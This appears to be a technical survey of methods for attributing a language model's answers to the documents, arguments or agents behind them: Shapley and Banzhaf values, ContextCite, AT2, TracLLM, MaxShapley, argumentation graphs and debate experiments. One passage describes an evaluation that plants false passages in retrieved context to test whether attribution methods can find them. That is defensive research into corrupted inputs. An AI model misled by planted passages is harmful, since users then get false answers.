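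Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* that when two features carry nearly the same information, no ranking can be true to each model, stay the same after retraining, and avoid ties. This is because retraining with a different random seed can reverse which feature the model relies on more. (They mistakenly describe Bilodeau and colleagues as proving that completeness and linearity can't coexist; Shapley values have both.) The problem doesn't arise for one prompt and one finished model, because A and B tie. But an auditor shouldn't expect the scores to hold for the model's next version.

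Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) raise a more basic objection in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of features that guarantees the output, whatever values the other features take. They proved that, for any number of features from four upwards, there are yes-or-no functions in which an irrelevant feature has the largest Shapley value.

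*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) gives an example with two features, each either 0 or 1. The output is 1 whenever feature 1 is 1. When feature 1 is 0, the output is −0.5 if feature 2 is 0 and 1.5 if feature 2 is 1. For the input where both features are 1, feature 2 is irrelevant because the value of feature 1 alone guarantees the output.

SHAP's value function holds some features fixed and averages the output over all values of the rest. The average is 0.75 with nothing fixed, 1 with feature 1 fixed, 1.25 with feature 2 fixed, and 1 with both fixed. Feature 1 therefore adds 0.25 when it is fixed first and subtracts 0.25 when it is fixed second, so its Shapley value is zero. Feature 2 adds 0.5 when it is fixed first and nothing when it is fixed second, so its Shapley value is 0.25.

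Létoffé and colleagues blame the averaging, not Shapley's formula, and *The Explanation Game* (2025) repeats this claim. They propose a value function that equals 1 if the fixed features guarantee the output and 0 if they don't. Shapley's formula then gives feature 1 a score of 1 and feature 2 a score of 0.

Deletion tests can produce the same kind of result, even though they don't average over imaginary versions of a document. One of the functions in Huang and Marques-Silva's paper translates into a contrived bridge case with three yearly measurements of the crack and a closure rule. The model recommends closure only when it has the rule and exactly two measurements, because two measurements can't rule out growth. All three show that the crack is stable, and fewer than two show no sign of growth. The engineer supplies all four documents, so the verdict is "keep open", and deleting the rule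 wouldn't change it. Yet the rule's Shapley value for "close" is 0.25, the largest of the four, while each measurement gets −0.083.

That score is calculated correctly, because the rule does matter when one measurement is missing, but it would mislead an auditor who wanted to know what the actual verdict depends on. Leave-one-out scores do better here, giving 0 to the rule and −1 to each measurement, though in the original bridge case they miss the crack entirely. An auditor would do well to compute both and investigate any large disagreement.

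### What a single number leaves out

*Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) points out that separate Shapley values can't show whether items reinforce or duplicate one another. The reason is clearest in a version of the formula that *InstaSHAP* (2025) favours. This version calculates what each group of items adds beyond the effects of the smaller groups inside it, then divides that amount equally among the group's members.

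In the bridge case, A and B are worth 0.2 each by themselves and C is worth 0.1. The pair A and B gets −0.2, because the second report of the crack adds nothing to the first. A and C together get an extra 0.5, because the crack and the rule reinforce each other, and so do B and C. All three together get −0.5, because that boost happens only once. A's share is therefore

0.2 − 0.2/2 + 0.5/2 − 0.5/3 = 0.183

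The three Shapley values don't show the duplication or the synergy between documents. They would be the same if the documents had separate effects of 18, 18 and 43 percentage points. In that case, withdrawing both A and B would lower the probability by 37 points, whereas in the bridge case it lowers it by 70.

One remedy is to score pairs as well. The Shapley interaction index measures how far the joint effect of two items differs from the sum of their separate effects, averaged over the other items that might be present. The difference for A and B is −0.2 without C and −0.7 with it, so their index is −0.45, which marks them as substitutes. The index for A and C is +0.25, which marks them as complements. But twenty sources make 190 pairs, and exact values again require testing every subset. *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure* (2024) therefore uses an approximation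 for language models.

If the duplicates are known, scoring them as a group is simpler. Yuan and colleagues found that an ablation-based method split the credit among copies of a fact. They also used software to search for copies and masked all the copies it found. In three models, this closed 78% of the gap between masking one location and masking every copy that annotators had marked.

### Checking scores against new deletions

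Defenders of deletion-based scores can respond to many of these objections by noting that an analyst can check the scores on new deletions, for instance with the linear datamodeling score. The random-guessing result is then a much weaker objection, because the analyst is testing the scores on the kind of question they are meant to answer.

Such a check can also reveal hidden interactions. A linear model fitted by least squares to all eight bridge prompts has the Banzhaf values as its slopes. It predicts a 50% probability of closure for a prompt containing only C, but the measured probability is 20%. An error that large is a sign that the effects don't simply add together.

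The reply applies only to deletions like those in the test. If each of twenty sources has a 50% chance of staying, only about one trial in 52,000 removes exactly one. Scores could therefore pass thousands of such trials and still be wrong about what happens when someone withdraws a single document. A good result also doesn't show how the model would respond to an edited or new document.

Further deletions can't settle how to share credit either. In the bridge case, the engineer already knows all eight probabilities, but the rules still give A different scores. Choosing between 0 and 0.183 depends on what the score will be used for.

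### When the model's outputs are random

So far v(S) has been a fixed number. Naudot and colleagues examined what happens to the axioms when each run of a language model can give a different answer.

Efficiency fails if the analyst runs the model again each time the formula uses a value. In the bridge case, v(C) enters C's score with a weight of +1/3 and the scores of A and B with −1/6 each, so it cancels out of the total. The values of all other subsets also cancel, except those of the empty prompt and the full one. But if the analyst estimates v(C) as 0.25 when scoring C and as 0.15 when scoring A and B, the total is off by 0.033.

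Symmetry and the null-player axiom hold only for measured effects. Two documents get the same score if their measured effects are identical in every comparison, and a document gets a score of zero if its measured effect is always zero. When outputs are random, these conditions are rarely met exactly, so a useless document will usually get a small nonzero score by chance.

Leave-one-out scores satisfy the same two axioms in this sense, but they fail the efficiency axiom even without randomness. A version of the Shapley value that needs less computation, and varies only a few neighbouring items at a time, satisfies only the null-player axiom. Naudot and colleagues do not consider additivity because they never combine value functions.

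Storing the result for each subset and reusing it restores efficiency, symmetry and the null-player axiom, because v(S) is then a fixed number again. It also reduces the number of runs needed for ten documents from 10,240 to 1,024. But users may then think the model is less random than it is, as Naudot and colleagues note. Averaging several runs for each subset reduces the noise, but without storage the scores still won't add up exactly. The stored results come from one set of draws, and another set would give different scores, so an auditor should repeat the whole procedure with fresh runs and report how much the scores vary.

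## Estimating the contribution of each source in a prompt

With only three documents, the engineer can test every combination. But m sources have 2^m subsets, so computing exact Shapley or Banzhaf values takes 1,024 runs for 10 sources and 1,048,576 for 20. At one run per second, 20 sources would take about twelve days for a single answer, so analysts estimate the values instead.

### Sampling orders and subsets

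Permutation sampling averages the value a source adds over a random sample of orders instead of all possible orders. The order is the sequence in which sources are added, and it doesn't affect their positions in the prompt. All orders share the run with no sources and the run with every source, so each new order of 20 sources needs only 19 more runs, and 100 orders need about 1,900.

In the bridge case, A's score of 0.183 has a typical error of 0.025 after 100 random orders, even if every outcome is exact. Halving that error takes 400 orders. *MaxShapley* also tests a version that follows each order with its reverse. If A arrives before B in one order, it arrives after B in the other, so high and low draws partly cancel. This cuts the typical error after 100 orders to 0.017.

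KernelSHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee proposed in 2017, turns the problem into a regression. The analyst draws random subsets, runs the model on each, and fits a linear formula that predicts the outcome by adding up one number for each source present. An unweighted fit to every subset would give Banzhaf values, so KernelSHAP weights the subsets unequally to get Shapley values. In the formula that Cohen-Wang and colleagues give, a subset containing s of the m sources has the weight

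(m − 1) / [ C(m, s) × s × (m − s) ]

where C(m, s) is the number of subsets of that size. The denominator is zero for the empty prompt and the full one, which makes their weights infinite, so the fitted formula has to match those two outcomes exactly. In the bridge case, this forces the three slopes to add up to 0.8. The other six subsets all have a weight of 1/3, and the best-fitting slopes are 0.183, 0.183 and 0.433, exactly the Shapley values. With 20 sources, more than half of the total weight falls on prompts that contain at most three sources or lack at most three.

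*Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of KernelSHAP on questions with five retrieved passages, where exact values take only 32 runs of the model. Randl and colleagues' own version collects one set of runs, fits KernelSHAP 200 times to random parts of that set, and averages the fits. The averages came closer to the exact values than a single fit did, without extra runs. They still varied more between repetitions than the estimates from a simpler variant, which tests each subset of passages together with its complement. For larger collections, Randl and colleagues allow ten runs per document, so ten documents need 100 runs instead of 1,024.

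In 2025, Nematov and colleagues also compared Shapley approximations for retrieved documents. According to *MaxShapley*, they found that KernelSHAP was more accurate and more efficient than the other approximations.

### ContextCite and sparse regression

ContextCite dates from 2024, and most of the newer methods compare themselves with it. It has four steps:

1. Split the supplied text into sources, usually sentences.
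2. Make a number of ablated prompts, often 32, by tossing a coin for each sentence to decide whether it stays.
3. Record the logit of the original answer's probability for each ablated prompt.
4. Fit a linear formula that predicts the logit from the sentences present, and use the slopes as scores.

The last step uses a form of regression called LASSO, which looks for the slopes that minimise

(1 / 2n) × Σ (observed logit − predicted logit)² + λ × Σ |slope|

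Here n is the number of ablated prompts, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues set λ to 0.01. The second term penalises every nonzero slope, so a sentence gets a nonzero score only if it improves the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty.

The penalty allows LASSO to work with so few runs. In one example, a model answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from an article of 98 sentences. Ordinary regression would have to estimate 99 numbers (98 slopes and a constant) from 32 results, and infinitely many formulas would fit those results perfectly. But only two sentences mattered much, so the outcomes fell into four clusters, depending on which of the two were present. LASSO can find such a pattern because the penalty favors formulas with few nonzero slopes. In theory, the number of runs needed grows in proportion to k × log(d), where d is the number of sources and k is the number that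 affect the answer. Doubling the article to 196 sentences would therefore require only about 15% more runs, while doubling the number of influential sentences would require twice as many.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested two small models on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, two of questions and one of news summaries. They compared ContextCite with four alternatives:

- attention, which averages the weights that the model gives to each source's tokens while writing the answer
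- gradients, which measure how sensitive the answer's probability is to tiny changes in the numbers that represent a source
- semantic similarity between the source and the answer
- leave-one-out scores

With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat all four. Attention came close on one model, Llama-3-8B, but did badly on the other, Phi-3-mini. Leave-one-out finds the single most important sentence by definition, but it needs a run for every sentence, and the Wikipedia articles in one dataset averaged 166 sentences.

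ContextCite's scores are closer to Banzhaf values than to Shapley values because the coin tosses make every subset equally likely. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues used KernelSHAP's weights in the same sparse regression, removing the top-scoring sentences had less effect on the answer, especially when the scores came from few runs. This is a reason to prefer equal weights for finding influential sentences, but not for dividing a payment.

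The method has some limitations. A linear formula fits poorly when many sentences repeat the same fact, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest checking its predictions on a few ablated prompts that weren't used to fit it. Suppose a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The second sentence follows from the first, which stays in place during the test, so the source that gave the birth year may get no credit for the age. Removing a sentence can also change the meaning of its neighbours. If a text mentions John, then Charlie, then what "he" does, deleting the sentence about Charlie makes "he" refer to John.

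Randl and colleagues found ContextCite far less faithful than their Shapley estimates. They attribute this to ContextCite scoring the whole output at once rather than token by token. However, their test used only five short passages per question. With so few passages, ContextCite's sparsity assumption helps little, and exact Shapley values take little compute anyway.

### Learning from attention

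ContextCite has to repeat all its computation for each new answer. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) introduced a method called AT2 that does most of its computation only once. It relies on attention heads, the parts of a language model that control how much information from each earlier token goes into the next one. A model has hundreds of heads with different functions. In one example about an American football game, one head focused on the field-goal distances that the answer mentioned, while two others focused on unrelated text. Averaging all the heads mixes useful signals with useless ones, which may be why simply averaging attention works for some models and fails for others.

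AT2 learns how far to trust each head. A source's score is

score(source) = Σ θ(h) × attention(h, source)

where the sum runs over all heads h, and θ(h) is the learned trust in head h. The training uses 2,000 example answers with 32 random ablations each, and adjusts the θ values until the summed scores correlate as closely as possible with the measured effects. This takes about 64,000 runs, as many as ContextCite would need for 2,000 answers. After that, scoring a new answer takes less than half the time of one run.

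In tests on two models, AT2 performed about as well as fitting a separate regression for each answer, which takes many ablations. This held even on Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention did poorly. Training AT2 on a general collection of instructions worked about as well as training it on the task itself. AT2 needs access to the attention weights, which companies that sell a model through an interface rarely provide. Its scores are predictions of ablation effects, so an auditor who relies on a particular score should still remove that source and measure the effect.

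### Faster leave-one-out scores

Leave-one-out scores answer a simpler question, and an analyst can compute them much faster than by running the whole prompt once per source. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, combine several shortcuts:

- **Reusing earlier work.** What a model computes for a token depends only on the text before it. When the analyst deletes the tenth sentence, the stored results for the first nine remain valid. This should halve the work, and in practice it made the calculation 1.6 times faster.
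- **Testing paragraphs before sentences.** In a text of ten paragraphs with five sentences each, the analyst removes each paragraph in turn, keeps the two that matter most, and then tests their ten sentences. This takes 20 deletions instead of 50, and the last ten use a much shorter prompt. In one dataset, the effect of removing a paragraph had a correlation of 0.97 with the sum of its sentences' scores.
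- **Using a smaller model.** A small model from the same family reads the large model's answer and estimates how its probability changes. Scores from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a correlation of 0.94 with those of a 70-billion-parameter one. Even a 1-billion-parameter model reached 0.88.

Together these shortcuts can make the calculation more than 300 times faster, so scoring an answer takes about a thirtieth of the time needed to generate it. Liu and colleagues can also use the small model to shortlist sentences, then check them with the large one. The ten sentences that the 8-billion-parameter model ranked highest included 85% of those with unusually large effects on the 70-billion-parameter model.

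Faster leave-one-out methods still underrate duplicated sources, and testing groups first could make this worse. If the inspection report and the newspaper article fall into different groups, both groups would look unimportant, and the first stage would discard both reports of the crack. Using a small model to estimate the scores can also introduce errors. If the large model learned the closure rule in training and the small one didn't, the small model's scores will overstate the importance of table C.

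### Searching a long context

Sometimes an analyst only wants to find which few passages, out of hundreds, contributed most to an answer. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) does this by repeatedly halving groups of passages. Suppose the prompt has 200 passages and the analyst wants the top five. The method splits the passages into eight groups of 25, estimates each group's Shapley value, keeps the five groups with the highest values, and cuts each of them in half. It scores the ten new groups, keeps the top five again, and repeats this until each group holds one passage. This takes six rounds, with at most ten groups to score in each.

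TracLLM also averages only the largest 20% of a passage's added values, because a plain average dilutes the effect of passages that matter mainly in combination. For example, if one passage says that Alice is taller than Bob and another says that Bob is taller than Charlie, neither does much to support the conclusion that Alice is taller than Charlie unless the other is present. In addition, TracLLM runs several scoring methods and takes each passage's highest score.

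This helps to find influential passages, but the scores no longer divide the total gain among the sources. In the bridge case with many orders, averaging the top 20% would give A and B about 0.62 each and C 0.60. These scores add up to more than twice the gain of 0.8, and C ranks last even though it has by far the largest Shapley value.

Wang and colleagues compared the methods by planting false passages among the 50 that a search tool retrieved for each question. With questions from the Natural Questions dataset and Llama-3.1-8B as the answering model, the results were:

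| Method | Planted passages found | Time per question |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 24% | 33 seconds |
| Permutation sampling, 10 orders | 82% | 152 seconds |
| ContextCite, 500 ablations | 83% | 180 seconds |
| Each passage tested alone | 87% | 2 seconds |
| TracLLM | 89% | 144 seconds |

Testing each passage alone means giving the model one passage at a time and recording the probability of the original answer. This method came within two percentage points of TracLLM and took about 1% as long. The experiment suited it unusually well, because testers planted five passages for each question and each could generally produce the wrong answer by itself. The same design explains why leave-one-out did so badly, since four planted passages usually remained after any deletion.

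Testing each passage on its own fails when passages work only in combination. In the bridge case, A or B alone raises the probability of closure to 0.3, but C alone raises it only to 0.2, so the test ranks C, the most important document, last. Wang and colleagues prove that TracLLM, when it uses exact Shapley values, finds every responsible passage if the answer needs all of them or if any one of them is enough. This guarantee doesn't cover the bridge recommendation, which needs the rule (C) and either report of the crack (A or B).

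### MaxShapley

All the methods so far run the answering model on altered prompts or look inside it. *MaxShapley* does neither. It needs only the ratings, from 0 to 1, of how well each source supports each key point, and the language model that gives them need not be the one that wrote the answer. Because only the best support for each point counts, the value of a set of sources S is

v(S) = Σ w(j) × max s(i, j)

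where s(i, j) is the support that source i gives to point j, the maximum is over the sources in S, and w(j) is the weight of the point. The experiments gave every point the same weight.

This value function makes exact Shapley values easy to compute. By the additivity axiom, each key point can have its own calculation, and a source's total is the weighted sum of the results. For one point, the method sorts the m ratings from lowest to highest, s(1) to s(m), with s(0) = 0. The source in position r gets

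score(r) = Σ [ s(k) − s(k − 1) ] / (m − k + 1)

with the sum running from k = 1 to r. In other words, the sources that reach a given level of support share the credit for that level equally.

Suppose three sources support a point with ratings of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. All three reach 0.3, so each gets 0.10 for that stretch. The two stronger sources split the stretch from 0.3 to 0.6 and gain 0.15 each. Only the strongest goes above 0.6, so it gets the remaining 0.3. The final scores are 0.10, 0.25 and 0.55, which add up to the highest rating, 0.9. The calculation doesn't use subsets of sources, and most of the work is rating every source against every point.

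The main tests used 100 questions, each with six sources, from MuSiQue, a dataset whose questions require facts from several documents. Two people labelled the relevant sources. If they marked two as relevant, the test took MaxShapley's two highest-scoring sources and divided the number of sources on both lists by the number on either list. This ratio, the Jaccard index, is 1 for identical lists and 1/3 for two-source lists that share one source. MaxShapley averaged 0.88 with 5.4% of the tokens that exact Shapley values required. KernelSHAP needed about 15 times as many tokens as MaxShapley for similar quality. On the full MuSiQue development set, which includes questions with longer chains of reasoning, MaxShapley's average was lower but above 0.70.

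The exact values in this comparison were an imperfect standard because they relied on a language model to grade the answer regenerated for each subset of sources. In one case, two answers both said, on the same evidence, that the writer Connie May Fowler was a memoirist, but the judge gave one 0.3 and the other 1.0 in all ten runs. Such inconsistent grading may explain why MaxShapley agreed with the human labels better than exact Shapley values did on the other two datasets.

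The most serious objection to MaxShapley is that it never reruns the model that wrote the answer, so it measures how well each source supports the answer rather than how much the source influenced it. If the model knew the closure rule from training and ignored table C, MaxShapley would still give the table full credit for the rule. It would also give no credit to a line that the model misread, even though that line caused a false claim in the answer.

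A high Jaccard index doesn't answer this objection, because the human labels also record relevance rather than use. The rankings' agreement with exact Shapley values is better evidence, since those values are computed by rerunning the model. That agreement was strong on two datasets and moderate on the third, by the paper's scale. Support might still be a reasonable basis for payment. A publisher whose article lets readers verify an answer has provided something useful, and an outsider can compute the scores without the AI company's cooperation.

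### Paying for documents, and paying for copies

In *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values*, Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026) reran the model with different sets of sources. They took 24 Amazon products, wrote two questions about each, and had a language model summarise the eight most relevant customer reviews for each question. Computing exact Shapley values requires generating a summary from each of the 255 nonempty sets of those reviews and scoring its usefulness. Ye and Yoganarasimhan used these values to test two simple rules for dividing payment among the reviews. Dividing the money equally gave an average error of more than 150%, and dividing it by each review's relevance to the question gave an error of more than 30%. Both errors are measured against the Shapley values, so they show unfairness only if one accepts the Shapley value as the fair payment.

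A document's relevance is a doubtful guide to whether a model uses it. Randl and colleagues measured how often the document that a search tool ranked first was not among the three that contributed most to the answer. This happened for between 16% and 77.5% of questions, depending on the models and the dataset.

Ye and Yoganarasimhan reduce the number of summaries needed by grouping reviews with similar meanings, treating each group as a single document, and dividing its Shapley value equally among its members. If eight reviews form four groups, the method needs 15 summaries instead of 255. For the same number of summaries, it came closer to the exact values than permutation sampling or KernelSHAP. This is consistent with the finding by Nematov and colleagues, who compared KernelSHAP with other general approximations, none of which uses the documents' content.

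Grouping also changes who gains from copying. In the example with sources rated 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, suppose the owner of the best source submits an identical copy under another name. All four sources now split the first 0.3 equally, the top three split the next 0.3, and the two copies split the last 0.3. The scores become 0.075, 0.175, 0.325 and 0.325. The answer hasn't improved and the total is still 0.9, but the owner's combined score has risen from 0.55 to 0.65 at the expense of the other two sources. With ten identical entries, it would be 0.82. This is the false-name problem that Burnat and Davidson studied. Exact computation doesn't prevent it, because the Shapley value itself rewards the copies.

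If the software puts both copies in one group, the group earns 0.55 and the owner gains nothing from the copy. That is an error of 0.10 relative to exact Shapley values, but a platform worried about fraud would prefer it. If a rival made the copy, however, splitting the group's 0.55 equally gives the original author 0.275, less than the 0.325 she would get without grouping. A cheat can also reword a copy until the software no longer recognises it. *MaxShapley* recommends removing duplicates or grouping sources where copies are likely, but neither step shows who wrote the text first. A payment scheme needs that information from elsewhere, such as publication dates.

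### Choosing a method

For up to about ten sources, an analyst who can read probabilities should usually test every subset. A thousand short runs are affordable for an important judgment, and the results can supply Shapley, Banzhaf and leave-one-out scores together. With more sources, the choice depends on the purpose:

| Purpose | Method | Access needed | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain one answer from many sources | ContextCite | Probabilities | 32 to 256 runs |
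| Explain thousands of answers from one model | AT2 | Attention weights | Less than one run, after about 64,000 for training |
| Learn whether withdrawing one source would matter | Leave-one-out, with AttriBoT's shortcuts if there are many sources | Probabilities | As little as a thirtieth of the time to write the answer |
| Find a few responsible passages in a very long text | Each passage alone, then TracLLM | Probabilities, or generated text for TracLLM | Seconds, then minutes |
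| Divide a payment by effect on the answer | Shapley values for groups of similar documents | Generated text and a way to score it | 2^g − 1 answers for g groups |
| Divide a payment by support for the answer | MaxShapley, after removing copies | The finished answer | One rating per source and key point |

Measuring influence is hardest when the analyst sees only the model's text. Wang and colleagues adapt TracLLM for this case by generating a new answer for each ablated prompt and measuring how many word sequences it shares with the original answer. This works for short factual answers, but a reworded answer can score as different even when the model's judgment is the same.

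If the judgment is a verdict, counting verdicts is safer, and random ablations need far fewer runs. Testing twenty documents one at a time takes 8,085 runs to detect a change from 50% to 60%. If a coin toss decides whether each document stays, every run provides evidence about all twenty, so about 770 runs give each document about 385 results with it and 385 without it. However, this comparison measures a document's average effect when about half of the others are missing, which is its Banzhaf value rather than its leave-one-out score.

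## Measuring arguments that depend on one another: debates and chains of reasoning

An analyst can delete document A from the prompt and the other documents still make sense, but deleting an argument often leaves others that don't make sense without it. Suppose the engineer gives the model a debate instead of documents. An advocate argues that the bridge should close because the crack is dangerous. The haulage company objects that the crack is harmless because it hasn't grown since the last inspection. The advocate replies that two measurements are too few to show this. If the analyst deletes the company's objection, the reply answers a point that nobody has made. The model might ignore the reply or infer the missing objection from it.

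Deletion can also fail because the model writes the deleted text again. Many models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. If an analyst deletes the sentence "I should check the closure rule" and lets the model continue, it may write nearly the same sentence two lines later. The answer then stays the same, so the sentence looks useless even though the answer depended on the idea.

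Either way, the analyst has to decide what to do with the text that came after the deleted piece. Keeping that text preserves the rest of the debate, but parts of it may no longer make sense. Having the models rewrite it produces a coherent debate, but the piece's measured contribution then includes the effect of everything it prompted others to say. A third option is to rerun nothing and instead record which arguments bear on which others.

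### Arguments as a graph

An argumentation graph represents each argument as a point and each attack as an arrow from the attacker to its target. Every argument starts with a basic strength between 0 and 1, and a rule called a semantics computes how much strength it keeps after the attacks. One such rule, the h-categorizer, starts every argument at 1 and sets

strength = 1 / (1 + sum of the attackers' strengths)

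No argument attacks the advocate's reply, so it keeps a strength of 1. The objection falls to 1/2, and the case for closure falls to 1 / (1 + 1/2) = 2/3. Without the reply, the case for closure would fall further, to 1/2. If there were no objection, it would stay at 1, with or without the reply.

*Measuring the Intensity of Attacks in Argumentation Graphs with Shapley Value* (Amgoud, Ben-Naim and Vesic, 2017) examines how to divide an argument's lost strength among the attacks on it. It keeps two of Shapley's axioms, efficiency and symmetry, and adds one called coherence. Coherence requires that an attack get the same share under two semantics if it does the same damage under both, whichever other attacks are present.

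They proved that the Shapley value is the only measure that satisfies all three. Other properties they wanted, such as a zero share for an attack that never does damage, follow from these. The proof doesn't use the additivity axiom, which they consider meaningless for arguments and which Doron-Arad and Mossel found hard to defend. It assumes that an attack can never help its target.

In one of their examples, three arguments attack a fourth. Two of them can each destroy the target alone, while the third, which is itself disputed, would only halve the target's strength. The shares are 5/12, 5/12 and 1/6. Leave-one-out scores would be zero for all three, because removing any one argument still leaves at least one that can destroy the target.

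The measure covers only direct attacks. In the bridge debate, the objection is the only direct attack on the case for closure, so the measure attributes the whole loss of 1/3 to it. The result doesn't show how much the reply helped.

An earlier proposal, *Coalitional games for abstract argumentation* (Bonzon, Maudet and Moretti, 2014), can credit the reply. It scores the arguments themselves for a user who values some of them. A set of arguments is worth the total value of those that survive within it. Suppose the user cares only about the case for closure and values it at 1. In the simpler version, an argument survives only if nothing in the set attacks it. The case for closure then scores 1/2, the objection −1/2 and the reply 0. In a fuller version, an argument also survives if others in the set defeat its attackers, and the scores become 5/6, −1/6 and 1/3. The reply scores 1/3 because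 it adds value only when it comes after both the case and the objection, which happens in a third of the possible orders.

### Graphs built from model debates

Real debates don't come with arrows, so somebody has to add them. Misra, Orvieto and colleagues (2026), in *GRASP*, have a language model read every ordered pair of arguments and rate from 0 to 1 how strongly one attacks the other. A debate with 20 arguments needs 380 ratings. A fixed formula then gives each argument j a strength:

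s(j) = [1 + 0.6 × Σ D(k, j) × s(k)] / [1 + Σ W(i, j) × s(i)]

W(i, j) is the rated attack of i on j. D(k, j) measures how far k defends j by attacking j's attackers, and is the product of the two ratings along each path from k through an attacker to j. The software repeats the calculation until the strengths settle. If both attacks in the bridge debate have a rating of 1, the objection settles at 1/2 and the case for closure at 1.6 / 1.5, or about 1.07. The case for closure would have had a strength of 1 without any attack, so under these settings an answered objection can strengthen the argument it attacks.

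GRASP is designed to make different judges agree. Six models ranked the arguments in 300 machine-written debates. When they ranked the arguments directly, their average agreement was 0.34 for arguments written independently and 0.31 for debates in turns, on a scale where 1 means identical orders and 0 means no relation. When each model only rated pairs and the formula did the ranking, agreement rose to about 0.62 in both settings. One argument for requiring search warrants ranked from 5th to 20th when models judged it directly, but under GRASP it came first for five models and second for the sixth. Without the formula, explaining the intended criterion to the models raised agreement slightly for independently written arguments and cut it to 0.06 for debates in turns.

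But judges can agree on scores that don't measure persuasiveness. Misra and colleagues found no correlation between GRASP scores and people's ratings of how convincing the arguments were. They present the scores as a measure of whether an argument withstands the attacks actually made against it. A false claim that nobody challenges can therefore score well, and a fluent argument can persuade a judge even if the other side answered it fully.

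Jin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ARGORA*, avoid part of this problem by letting the graph make the decision. Several expert models propose answers and argue for and against them. A coordinating model arranges the arguments in a tree beneath each answer and gives each one a base score. A formula works upwards from the ends of the branches, and the answer with the highest final strength wins. To measure an argument's contribution, the software cuts the link between the argument and the one above it, and recalculates:

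Δ(x) = strength of the answer − strength of the answer with x's link cut

Removing x also removes every argument beneath it, so no reply is left without its target. Suppose the base scores are 0.8 for closure, 0.4 for the objection and 0.75 for the reply. In the default formula, DF-QuAD, a single attacker with strength s reduces its target's score by the fraction s. The reply reduces the objection to 0.1, which leaves closure at 0.72. Removing the reply would lower closure to 0.48, so the reply's Δ is +0.24. Removing the objection would restore closure to 0.8, so the objection's Δ is −0.08. Leave-one-out scores don't have to add up to the total effect. Here they sum to +0.16, although the objection and reply together lowered closure by 0.08.

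Duplicate arguments would cause the usual trouble, so the software discards close paraphrases before it builds the tree.

With GPT-4o-mini in every role, the graph's decisions were mostly at least as good as those of simpler methods. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, ARGORA answered 88.2% of questions correctly, against 82.4% for a majority vote of three runs with a similar prompt. On the medical questions in MedQA, it scored 81.6%, slightly below the 82.2% for a plain majority vote. Where the experts disagreed, the argument stage corrected more answers than it made wrong on six of the seven benchmarks.

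These results show that the graph can choose answers well, but not that it explains a judge's decisions. When the formula picks the answer, Δ is exactly what the argument contributed to that choice. But a model supplied the base scores, and the graph can't show why the reply got 0.75. Jin and colleagues also have a separate judge read a condensed transcript without the graph's scores. If this judge disagrees with the graph confidently enough, the software looks for a link whose removal would change the graph's answer to match the judge's. Cutting that link makes the two agree, but the link may have nothing to do with what persuaded the judge.

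Anyone who draws a graph to explain another model's verdict therefore still has to test the graph's scores by deleting each argument together with the replies that depend on it.

### Removing speeches and speakers

An analyst who removes speeches from the end of a debate backwards never leaves a reply without its target. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) use this kind of design in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. A strong model proposes a solution to a programming or logic problem, and a weaker model judges whether it is correct. The experiment varies what else the judge reads:

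| Condition | What the judge reads besides the problem |
|---|---|
| Openings-only consultancy | The solution |
| Consultancy | The solution and the proposer's defence of it |
| Openings-only debate | The solution and the first speech of a critic, who may agree or disagree |
| Debate | The solution, the critic's first speech and the later speeches from both sides |

They tested five pairs of models on either 976 programming problems or 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. They scored the judge by macro-F1, which averages its performance on correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't score well by approving everything. In three pairs, the judge scored 14.0, 14.0 and 15.7 points higher with debate than with consultancy. In the other two, the differences were 1.4 and −0.2 points, which chance could explain.

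Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, and almost all the benefit came from the critic's first speech. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a separate account of the experiments by the same researchers, reports that the judges in the three successful pairs gave the same verdict with and without rebuttals in 94–99% of cases.

One programming problem shows how a speech like that works. The task was to build a tree with n nodes in which the sizes of all the subtrees add up to a given number. The proposed program rejected only totals below n, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge worked through the supplied examples and approved the program. When the critic pointed out the correct minimum, the judge tried three nodes with a total of 3, saw that the minimum was 5, and rejected the program.

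A correct objection can also have no effect. In one of the unsuccessful pairs, the critic pointed out that a program failed when n was 0, and the judge dismissed this by describing a special case that the code didn't contain. Adding a critic also seems to have made this judge, gpt-oss-20B, check solutions for itself less often. Elasky and colleagues found that, in the cases it got right, it had checked the solution 82% of the time under consultancy, 31% under debate and 16% under openings-only debate.

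The size of the benefit also depends on the judge's instructions. With a simpler prompt, one of the 14-point gains shrank to 7.3 points. The finding that rebuttals added nothing is a leave-one-out result, measured when the judge had already read the critic's opening. The experiment didn't test whether a rebuttal that repeated the same objection would have worked without the opening.

Removing a whole participant has a wider effect, because the others then talk and act differently. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agents that Matter*, treat the models in a team as players in a cooperative game and run the team with different members missing. Leave-one-out scores identified the key members about as well as Shapley values and similar methods, and used between 2.2 and 11.9 times fewer resources. *Agent That Matters* reports a similar result for MetaGPT, a system in which models play the staff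 of a software company. The product manager was nearly indispensable, while the quality-assurance engineer added little or made things worse.

Leave-one-out probably works well in such teams because nobody else can do the coordinator's job. Two members who could each do the same job would both score zero, like documents A and B.

Scores also depend on whether the analyst removes an agent or replaces the model behind it. A team may be unable to run without its coordinator, so a high score for the coordinator after removal may reflect its place in the system more than the quality of its ideas. When Lu and colleagues kept every role but swapped in a different model, credit spread much more evenly. In centrally coordinated teams on PlanCraft, a planning task set in Minecraft, evenness rose from 0.58 to 0.93, where 1 means equal shares.

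A method that takes less compute is to have a model predict how the team would have done without one member. On PlanCraft, these predictions were wrong in 30–52% of cases, mostly because the model predicted success where the real team failed. Using a more capable model didn't reliably make them more accurate.

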